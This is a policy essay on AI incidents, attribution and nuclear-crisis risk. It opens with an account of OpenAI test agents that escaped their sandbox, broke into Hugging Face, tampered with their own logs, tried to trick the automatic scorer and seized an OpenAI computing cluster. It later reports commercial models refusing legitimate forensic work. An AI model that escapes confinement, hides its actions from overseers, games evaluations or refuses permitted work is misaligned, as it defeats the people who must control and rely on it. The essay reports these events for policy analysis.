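In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models' hacking ability on 898 exercises. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they used an internal software store to exchange messages, exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store, and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

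OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack.

By the time Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had worked out that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off about odd behaviour on OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

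The motive took longer to establish. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers, and they had put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions. The break-in didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get round (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). METR and Redwood worked from some 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, none of which a foreign government would have had.

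The June breach of the Australian Medicare portal was far smaller. OpenAI discovered it only through a later review of billions of test and training runs. In September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, and mentioned that the model had created a small test file on the server. At a press conference on 24 September, two weeks after that email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators were still looking into the files the agent had written and whether it had affected other government systems (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). One journalist asked whether a state was behind the breach.

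A reporter in an allied country could reasonably ask that, and officials in a rival country would ask it much sooner. Suppose the July agents had broken into ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have found several previously unknown software flaws being used at once, which usually suggests a well-funded intelligence service. They would also have found an attempt to alter the site's code, which looks like a plan to infect everyone who downloads from it. (At Hugging Face, the agents did modify a private code repository, but the change never reached the company's products.) The investigators would then have found a network address belonging to OpenAI, which has a US military contract.

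If Beijing had asked on 14 July whether this was an American operation, Washington would have said no. OpenAI would also have denied it, because it didn't know yet. A week later the company would have had to retract its denial, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt Washington's too.

Some evidence would have pointed the other way. The agents sent some of their output to public pages, got in each other's way, and complained about it on the message board. A careful spy agency would not work like this, although governments sometimes hire careless hackers.

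If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the breach would have gone unnoticed or looked like routine espionage. The test file would have been more worrying, because investigators would have had to rule out that it was a back door. OpenAI would also have faced an awkward decision about whether to tell a rival government how that government's server could be broken into, and might have wanted Washington's permission first. Neither incident alone would have been likely to bring two nuclear powers close to war, but the Hugging Face break-in might have been much harder to explain away during a standoff over Taiwan.

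Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's actions generally count as the state's own only in limited cases, such as when the state directs or controls them. In practice, governments sometimes link a company's actions to its state on weaker grounds. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of copying American models by harvesting their output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the charge groundless. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, Chinese officials could likewise infer that Washington probably knew.

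Such cases will probably recur. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident" to AI. In a complicated system whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when the system has safety devices. Jackson thinks governments should expect AI accidents to keep happening and plan for them. The July case fits Perrow's description well. OpenAI's security staff had noticed the agents' message board on 27 June and decided the test did not need to stop.

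### Tracing an operation to its source

Investigators first save logs and disk copies from the affected machines before anyone can wipe them, then reconstruct how the intruder got in and what it touched. Next they compare the code, rented servers and working hours with those of earlier operations, which may identify a known group of hackers. To connect the group to a government and learn whether its leaders gave the order, they usually need intercepted messages or a human source. Analysts then state a conclusion with low, moderate or high confidence, and politicians decide whether to publish it.

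Any of this evidence can mislead. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea had built their program to resemble North Korean work. The table shows the time between some well-known incidents becoming public and the first formal American accusation, and includes the Hugging Face case for comparison.

| Incident | Became public | Who named whom | Time taken |
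|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures: files stolen and computers wiped | 24 November 2014 | US named North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry: ransomware spread worldwide | 12 May 2017 | US named North Korea, December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya: destructive program spread from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | US named Russia, 15 February 2018 | Over 7 months |
| Winter Olympics: networks disrupted | February 2018 | US charged Russian officers, October 2020 | 2 years 8 months |
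| SolarWinds: back door in software | 13 December 2020 | US formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 4 months |
| Viasat: satellite modems disabled | 24 February 2022 | US named Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 days |
| Hugging Face: break-in by AI agents | 16 July 2026 | OpenAI named itself, 21 July 2026 | 5 days |

These intervals overstate how long governments take to identify an attacker. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya with high confidence by November 2017, three months before the public accusation but still more than four months after the attack. The Sony case was quick partly because, according to the *New York Times*, American spies had broken into North Korean networks years earlier. Good attribution can therefore depend on the same kind of intrusion that creates Buchanan's dilemma. A government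 that gave up such intrusions to reassure its rival would also be slower to identify an attacker.

AI already speeds up the technical part of an investigation. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in hours instead of days, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). The Record reported that commercial AI models refused to help with the forensic work, so the company had to run an openly available model on its own machines. Even with the actions reconstructed, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare notes to establish who owned the intruder. OpenAI had found stolen passwords, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's network address and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Rival governments would be reluctant to exchange such details because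 doing so would reveal how much each could see.

### Why the first hours matter

Leaders can't postpone every decision until they have the evidence. Within hours of a serious failure, they have to choose whether to disconnect networks, raise the alert level of their forces or move ships. The rival can see some of these steps and will draw its own conclusions. The AI Frontiers essay also warns that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and had time to discard them. A warning of incoming nuclear missiles leaves roughly 15 to 30 minutes to decide, and newer weapons that manoeuvre in flight may leave less than ten.

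In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, in part because some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. By the end of the month, the FBI had traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California, who had help from a young Israeli. The suspicion had been reasonable, but the timing made the case against Iraq look stronger than it was. The United States did not launch any strikes over the break-ins. Investigators found the hackers within a few weeks, but a president facing the Arizona failure might not have that long.

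Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points and emergency procedures would help both countries clarify facts and intentions at this early stage. In the July case, though, OpenAI could not have supplied the crucial fact before 20 July, no matter how good the communication channel was.

### Can governments afford to wait?

Governments often wait before responding, which is the best reason to think that misreadings will rarely lead to war. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the security-clearance files of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said American spies would have done the same given the chance. The Obama administration never formally accused Beijing. A government that keeps quiet protects its sources,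 avoids public pressure to retaliate, and can change its mind without embarrassment. Players in crisis exercises have often been cautious too when they weren't sure who had attacked them.

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and Axelrod, 2017) models an exchange between an attacker and a victim who may or may not be able to assign blame. In some conditions in the model, the victim does best to tolerate the attack. There are also conditions in which an accident, or a third party making mischief, can upset a peace that would otherwise hold.

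Waiting to respond is easiest when the damage is already done and the victim's weapons are safe. If personnel files are stolen, for example, nothing gets worse if the response comes six months later. Entanglement makes waiting harder, because leaders who think they are losing their missile warning have a reason to act quickly even if they would like to know more.

Runaway agents pose a different difficulty, because the operation may continue while the victim waits. After leaving Hugging Face on 13 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its computing clusters. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, which it began doing once it noticed them.

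## Do cyberattacks lead to wider war?

So far, cyberattacks have almost never led to wider war. States have broken into each other's networks for decades, sometimes causing damage, and the victims have rarely responded with armed force. But nobody has used a cyberattack to kill large numbers of people in a nuclear-armed state. Evidence about that kind of attack, and about attacks by AI systems that nobody controls, comes mostly from surveys and from exercises in which people act out an invented crisis.

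### The historical record

Brandon Valeriano, an American political scientist, and several co-authors have catalogued publicly known cyber operations between rival states and find that the rivals rarely responded with anything more severe. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, counts 148 espionage operations between 2000 and 2016, or 54 per cent of the total. Another 89, or 33 per cent, were disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. The remaining 35 or so, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, aimed at more lasting damage.

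Jensen and Valeriano argue in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019) that cyber operations have given great powers a way out of crises. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and attacks that overloaded Turkish websites instead of military force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States carried out a limited cyber operation instead of an air strike. Both examples support the argument, but in each the cyber operation answered a physical attack, so they offer little evidence of how a state would respond to a destructive cyberattack.

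Past operations provide only limited evidence about the risk of war. If none of the roughly 272 operations in the Cato paper caused a war, and each had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance of that outcome is (1 − *p*)²⁷², which stays above one in twenty as long as *p* is below about 1.1 per cent. But more than half of these operations were espionage, which states expect of each other. For the 35 damaging operations alone, the limit on *p* rises to about 8 per cent. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and real operations aren't independent of each other. Still, 35 attacks without a war can't rule out a risk of 8 per cent per attack, which would be alarming.

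The catalogue also includes only operations that became public. Secret attacks may have provoked secret retaliation, although a secret war is much less likely. States have also responded to hackers with armed force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace but not yet beyond it.

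The "not yet" may depend on when the attack comes. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that the same capabilities can calm one situation and inflame another. In quiet times, a state can use a cyber operation to release pressure instead of doing something more violent. But an operation can also spark a crisis by itself, and in a serious crisis governments may use stronger cyber weapons they had been saving. Once war looks likely, the calming effect may reverse, because a surprise attack on the enemy's networks is most valuable at the start of the fighting. The operations Valeriano and Jensen counted come mostly from quieter times, so they are better evidence about those times than about times when war looks likely.

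Despite this record, Valeriano and Jensen warned in the Cato Institute paper that American policy was moving from spying towards offensive operations after US Cyber Command published a more aggressive strategy in 2018. They thought this shift could cause inadvertent escalation between great powers, and recommended sharing intelligence and repairing weak systems instead.

### Do people treat a cyberattack like a bomb?

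Governments might hold back after cyberattacks because the attacks have done little harm, or because they see a cyberattack as a different kind of act from a bombing even when the harm is the same (Hoover Institution, 2020). Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested these explanations in a survey experiment published in 2019. They described attacks to members of the American public, keeping the harm the same but changing whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it was just as serious.

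In December 2018 and January 2019, Jensen and Valeriano worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel about how to respond to an international crisis. Participants advised one of two fictional nuclear powers, which were long-standing rivals with a territorial dispute. Jensen and Valeriano varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether participants could respond with cyber operations. They report that people tended not to choose military force if they had a cyber option, even where attitudes were more aggressive.

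This result complicates the case for cyber-restraint agreements. Two governments that gave up all cyber operations against each other would also give up a milder alternative to missiles. A promise to leave only certain targets alone would preserve that alternative.

The public's survey answers are weak evidence of what a president would do, but they do suggest that a president who chose restraint would face less public anger after a cyberattack than after a bombing. People with more relevant experience have also been cautious. The Atlantic Council paper summarises a 2016 study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which players were reluctant to use powerful cyber weapons even when armed forces were already involved. It also summarises Schneider's analysis of war games that government officials played between 2011 and 2016. The officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional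 strikes, and feared that these weapons could make nuclear escalation more likely.

### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied that fear with a game large enough to work as an experiment. They divided 580 people, 71 per cent of them American, into 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. Most players were senior professionals, and about one in six had nuclear or cyber expertise.

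In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told other teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, did both for a third group and did neither for a fourth. The scenarios were otherwise the same for every team.

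Many theorists would expect the teams that feared losing control of their weapons to be the dangerous ones. The results went the other way:

| What the team had | Raised nuclear alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with a cyber weapon used them in the second. Teams that had only a weakness often became more careful because they doubted that their own missiles would work and didn't want to test them.

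The cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Many paired it with air or naval strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces, hoping to destroy them while the neighbour couldn't launch. Some players thought a hidden cyberattack was less likely to escalate than a visible strike, even though it would disable another country's nuclear weapons. Players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness, although the researchers had described both in nearly identical, equally uncertain language. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

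Vulnerability to cyberattack created a different danger, because some teams tried to protect their deterrent from hacking by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful cyberattack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under an arrangement like that, a successful hack, or a mistaken report of one, could start a nuclear war.

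The percentages for nuclear use are based on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is roughly six teams. The researchers deliberately gave players an unrealistically powerful weapon, and no opponent could respond to the teams' plans. Players learned of the weakness from a briefing sheet, so the game can't show how people would behave if they mistook espionage for an attack on their nuclear deterrent. Acton (2020) raises that concern in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*.

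The finding about overconfidence still matters for AI, because a government whose AI systems are good at finding software flaws has more reason to think it has such a weapon. Whether the weapon would work depends partly on how the rival has built its networks. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental nuclear use. Schneider and colleagues earlier recommended spreading command systems across more nodes and links to make attackers less sure of success.

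### What happens when people die

In the surveys and the nuclear game, cyberattacks were mostly one of several tools. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025), Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri asked what American leaders would do after a cyberattack that killed Americans at home. They ran three games at CSIS, each with about ten experts from government, industry and research playing the president's senior advisers. At the end they asked the players whether the United States was at war.

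| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence in the culprit | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

After the attack on the dam, players called for military strikes at once. One raised the possibility of overthrowing the Iranian government. In the other two games, players wanted to punish the attacker without starting a world war, but uncertainty about who was responsible held them back. Some were willing to blame Russia publicly before the evidence was complete, because they feared that waiting would invite another attack. Others preferred to wait, and players warned that it might be difficult to win allies' support for a forceful response based on an unproven charge.

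The strong vote in the China game is weaker evidence about cyberattacks than it seems, because in the scenario China had also blockaded Taiwan and disrupted American military communications. Players did not see any one of these acts as enough to count as war. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. In the Arizona case, too, American leaders would probably care more about what the Chinese navy was doing than about the state of the servers.

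When the organisers asked about the attacker's intent, most players said it didn't matter. One player in the Iran game cared about results and about changing Iran's calculation of risk. This suggests that a spy who broke a cooling plant by accident might not be excused. But the players were judging attacks that were plainly deliberate and had killed people, so their answers are weaker evidence about an outage that destroyed only equipment.

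The players also learned that they might not have a cyber response ready, because those playing intelligence and cyber chiefs said an operation against Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. In the Atlantic Council survey, by contrast, the cyber option was already available to participants. If governments can't quickly find a milder response, they may lack the outlet that Jensen and Valeriano describe when they most need it.

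Harding and colleagues acknowledge that three games can't establish why players favoured force. The deadliest attack was also the most clearly attributed, and it came from the weakest enemy, Iran. Players may have favoured force because thousands had died, because they were sure who was responsible, or because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The researchers propose 30 to 40 more games to distinguish between these explanations.

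### When the attacker is an AI system

In 2025 a RAND team ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players faced a crisis that the obvious suspects had not caused (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The team held four sessions of about two hours each, with 50 players in all. Seven were current or former heads or senior leaders of US government agencies, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. They acted as the committee that advises the president on national security.

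The players first learn that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, investigators trace it to AI agents that no one controls, which are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

Before that revelation, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of further Chinese moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread. The players recognised that they couldn't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

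A wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could therefore do more damage than a delay. If American forces had moved towards Taiwan, Beijing would have had little reason to believe a sudden request for help with a rogue AI agent. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before a crisis, for dealing with a rogue agent. In one session, players pointed out that such an agent would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A channel that ran over those networks might be useless or, worse, carry forged messages.

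These sessions are useful for finding out what officials would need, but they can't measure how likely war is. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each response. Nobody played China, and the organisers supplied the correct attribution after a week, which real investigators might not manage. The organisers chose to explore a loss of control over AI, so the exercise isn't evidence that such a loss is likely.

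Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. This is the preventive motive, and it reverses the order of events in the robot exercise because fear of a rival's AI comes before the attack. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. The result doesn't show that real governments would attack, but some players could see a reason to.

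*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes crisis exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals rather than a foreign government used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download and run.

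In the exercise, the officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of dealing with it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. They wanted help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow, and they debated whether to share information about the threat with potential adversaries. The exercise offers almost no evidence about war between nuclear powers, but it does suggest that a government might be slow to use a crisis channel because its own officials haven't yet agreed that there is a crisis.

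### Why games are limited evidence

No game can reproduce what it is like to decide whether millions of people live or die. Players know they will go home afterwards, which may make them bolder than real leaders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, also point out that games push people to act, whereas a real government can often choose to do nothing. Both effects would make games more violent than real crises. But players in a two-hour exercise don't get exhausted, lose relatives or hear crowds demanding revenge, so games could also be less violent than real crises.

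League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, criticize most wargames for having too few runs and too many uncontrolled differences between them. Schneider and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing only the cyber weapon and the weakness. The CSIS and RAND exercises had more detailed scenarios and more experienced players, but their results can't be used to estimate probabilities. Wargames are most useful when they expose a problem that nobody had planned for, such as two responses that can't both be carried out.

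AI models can play a war game thousands of times cheaply, which could solve the problem of small numbers, but two studies that used them got very different results. In one, Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. In the other, League and Dawson ran three versions of a game between two nuclear powers. In the first, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. The models used nuclear weapons only in the third, where League and Dawson ordered the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

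They ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to know why their results differ from Payne's. Their models could describe any move in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie also suggest that AI players escalate because the text used to train them contains far more about threats and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis down. Whatever the cause, a result that depends so heavily on one line of instructions is no basis for predicting how leaders in Washington or Beijing would behave.

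Running the game more often doesn't solve this, because a thousand runs of one model measure that model precisely but don't remove its biases. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. League and Dawson still want more research on AI players because governments may soon take advice from such systems in real crises. That is a good reason to study the models, but it doesn't justify using them in place of people.

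In CSIS's game *Red Kraken*, held on 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent played Beijing. The organisers had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI tools that manage freight, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

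The agent first disrupted ports on the American west coast for about three to five days. When the Americans strengthened the main transport hubs, it moved on to the software companies that connect shippers with ports. In the last round it attacked AI systems that forecast demand and route cargo, corrupting the data people would use to make decisions. CSIS concludes that China could use such a campaign to delay American forces while leaving Washington unsure whether it was seeing a signal or the start of a war.

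The exercise was a sensible way to search for weak points, but it provides little evidence about escalation because the players allocated defences and did not decide whether to retaliate. CSIS also says the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but an agent that imitates past Chinese operations may not do what Chinese leaders would order in a war over Taiwan.

### Would AI end the pattern of restraint?

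Michael Sulmeyer, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy until early 2025, thinks AI will make cyberattacks much more powerful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) starts from the same history as the optimists. States have almost always used cyber weapons tactically, against particular targets and with limited results, even though people have long called these weapons strategic, meaning able to have broad and lasting effects on a whole country.

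Sulmeyer names three reasons. Attackers couldn't confidently predict what an operation would do, they had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and they couldn't assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI will affect all three, but mainly the shortage of experts, because AI agents can do work that once required human hackers.

The point about experts already has some support, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human hacker directing them. But the episode also fits Sulmeyer's view that AI won't lift every limit equally, since OpenAI didn't know for a week where its agents had been. A state with agents like these could hit many more targets at once without being much better at predicting where the damage would stop. It would be more likely to cross a rival's red line by accident.

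How much Sulmeyer's argument weakens the historical evidence depends on why past cyberattacks didn't lead to war. If governments held back because the damage was small, the argument is a serious problem for the optimists, since AI would remove that reason for restraint. If governments held back because they see cyberattacks as a different kind of act, or because they fear fighting a nuclear power, their restraint could continue despite the change in technology.

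There is evidence that both the means of an attack and the harm it does affect how forcefully people respond. Kreps and Schneider found that people respond less forcefully to a cyberattack than to other attacks that do equal harm. Players in a CSIS war game who faced thousands of deaths at the Hoover Dam wanted air strikes regardless of the means, although the attacker was Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet run the most informative test, with thousands of deaths, clear attribution, and China or Russia as the attacker. The fear of nuclear war would probably still restrain both sides, but the 35 damaging operations of 2000 to 2016 offer little guidance about an attack that leaves a country without power for weeks.

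Experts have predicted devastating cyberattacks for decades, and so far the predictions have mostly failed. Defenders will have AI too, so more capable attackers won't necessarily do more damage. The number of capable attackers is the harder problem. If criminal gangs and smaller states can run operations that once required a major power's resources, a skilled break-in will no longer imply that one of a few governments was responsible. American investigators looking at the dark data centre in Arizona would have many more suspects, and the culprit could more easily frame China.

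## What have hotlines and incident agreements between other nuclear rivals achieved?

Washington and Moscow have been creating channels to explain their actions to each other since 1963, and India and Pakistan have several of their own. The channels that carry routine notices and lists have long been used, even in years when relations were terrible. Leaders have used the better-known emergency lines far less, and nobody can show that any of them prevented a war.

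| Agreement | Who contacts whom | About what | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | American and Soviet (now Russian) leaders | Any emergency | Teletype, later satellite, fax and email |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | The two governments | Nuclear accidents, and strange readings from missile warning systems | The hotline, if urgent |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | The two navies | Close encounters between ships or aircraft | Signals at sea, naval attachés, a yearly meeting |
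| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Duty officers in Washington and Moscow | Arms control notices, including missile launches from 1988 | A data link with staff on duty day and night |
| India-Pakistan non-attack agreement, 1988 | The two foreign ministries | Locations of nuclear sites | Diplomats hand over lists each 1 January |
| India-Pakistan military hotline, revived in 1990 | The two heads of military operations | Border firing and ceasefires | Telephone |
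| US-Russian cyber measures, 2013 | Technical teams, duty officers and senior security officials | Hacking incidents | Data exchange, the 1987 centres, a secure voice line |

### The hotline between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages. At one point the Americans had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how the crisis revived an idea that had made no progress in 1958. The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

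The Cold War hotline linked teletype machines in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, and was never a red telephone. The two sides exchanged written messages because a spoken conversation left more room for misunderstanding, according to *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War*, an article on the History channel's website. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated.

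Washington and Moscow first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel was at war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages. One of the most useful was a short message on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet commanders would have had to guess why American warplanes were heading towards the fighting.

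Two days later, on 10 June, Kosygin used the same line to warn of a clash and a "grave catastrophe" if the fighting did not stop within hours. He had complained repeatedly that Israel's actions didn't match Johnson's assurances. Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. The war ended that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Still, a clear threat isn't always worse than a vague one. Johnson learned from this one how little time he had, and his government was already pressing Israel for a ceasefire.

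Later leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs of sending a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But nobody used the hotline in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. The historians Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, whom Miller cites, take this as a sign that Moscow wasn't interested in calming things down. They also found that hotline messages moved so much faster than ordinary diplomacy that the leaders overlooked the results of an important meeting between their own diplomats.

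The hotline's equipment has also been a constant worry. The first cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with a plough. The two countries added satellite links in 1978, fax in 1986 and email in 2008. But the strategist Desmond Ball warned in 1991 that the hotline was not designed to survive a nuclear war, so it would probably fail when leaders needed it to stop one. Players in RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents had a similar fear about telecommunications that the agents had already compromised.

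### Rules for accidents and close calls

A hotline is of little help if neither government knows when to use it, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents tried to settle this in advance. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Hacking a warning radar would arguably count as such interference, which makes the agreement a close precedent for one on AI incidents.

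The word "if" weakens the agreement because it lets each government decide for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report. In November 1979 data from a test scenario got into the live computers of the American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers realised within minutes that the attack wasn't real. The error became public, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter to complain about the danger it had caused. American lawyers could have argued that the agreement didn't apply, since no sensor had detected anything, and few governments will tell a rival about an embarrassing mistake when the wording gives them an excuse not to.

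In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other, aimed guns at each other and occasionally collided. Under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the two navies promised to keep their distance, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. They report collisions through naval attachés, and their officers meet once a year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but never stopped. An agreement on safe manoeuvring can't settle a dispute about where ships may go, or stop a government that wants to intimidate another. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there. In April 2016, Russian jets made what looked like attack runs over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

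The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of proposals for a permanent institution to prevent nuclear war. The centres opened the following year in the State Department and in what is now Russia's defence ministry. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, they use similar equipment to the hotline but are separate from it. They exchange the information that other agreements require, while the hotline is for heads of government. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area.

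A notice can fail even after it arrives if it isn't passed on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, having told Russia in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Australian officials had a milder version of this problem with OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

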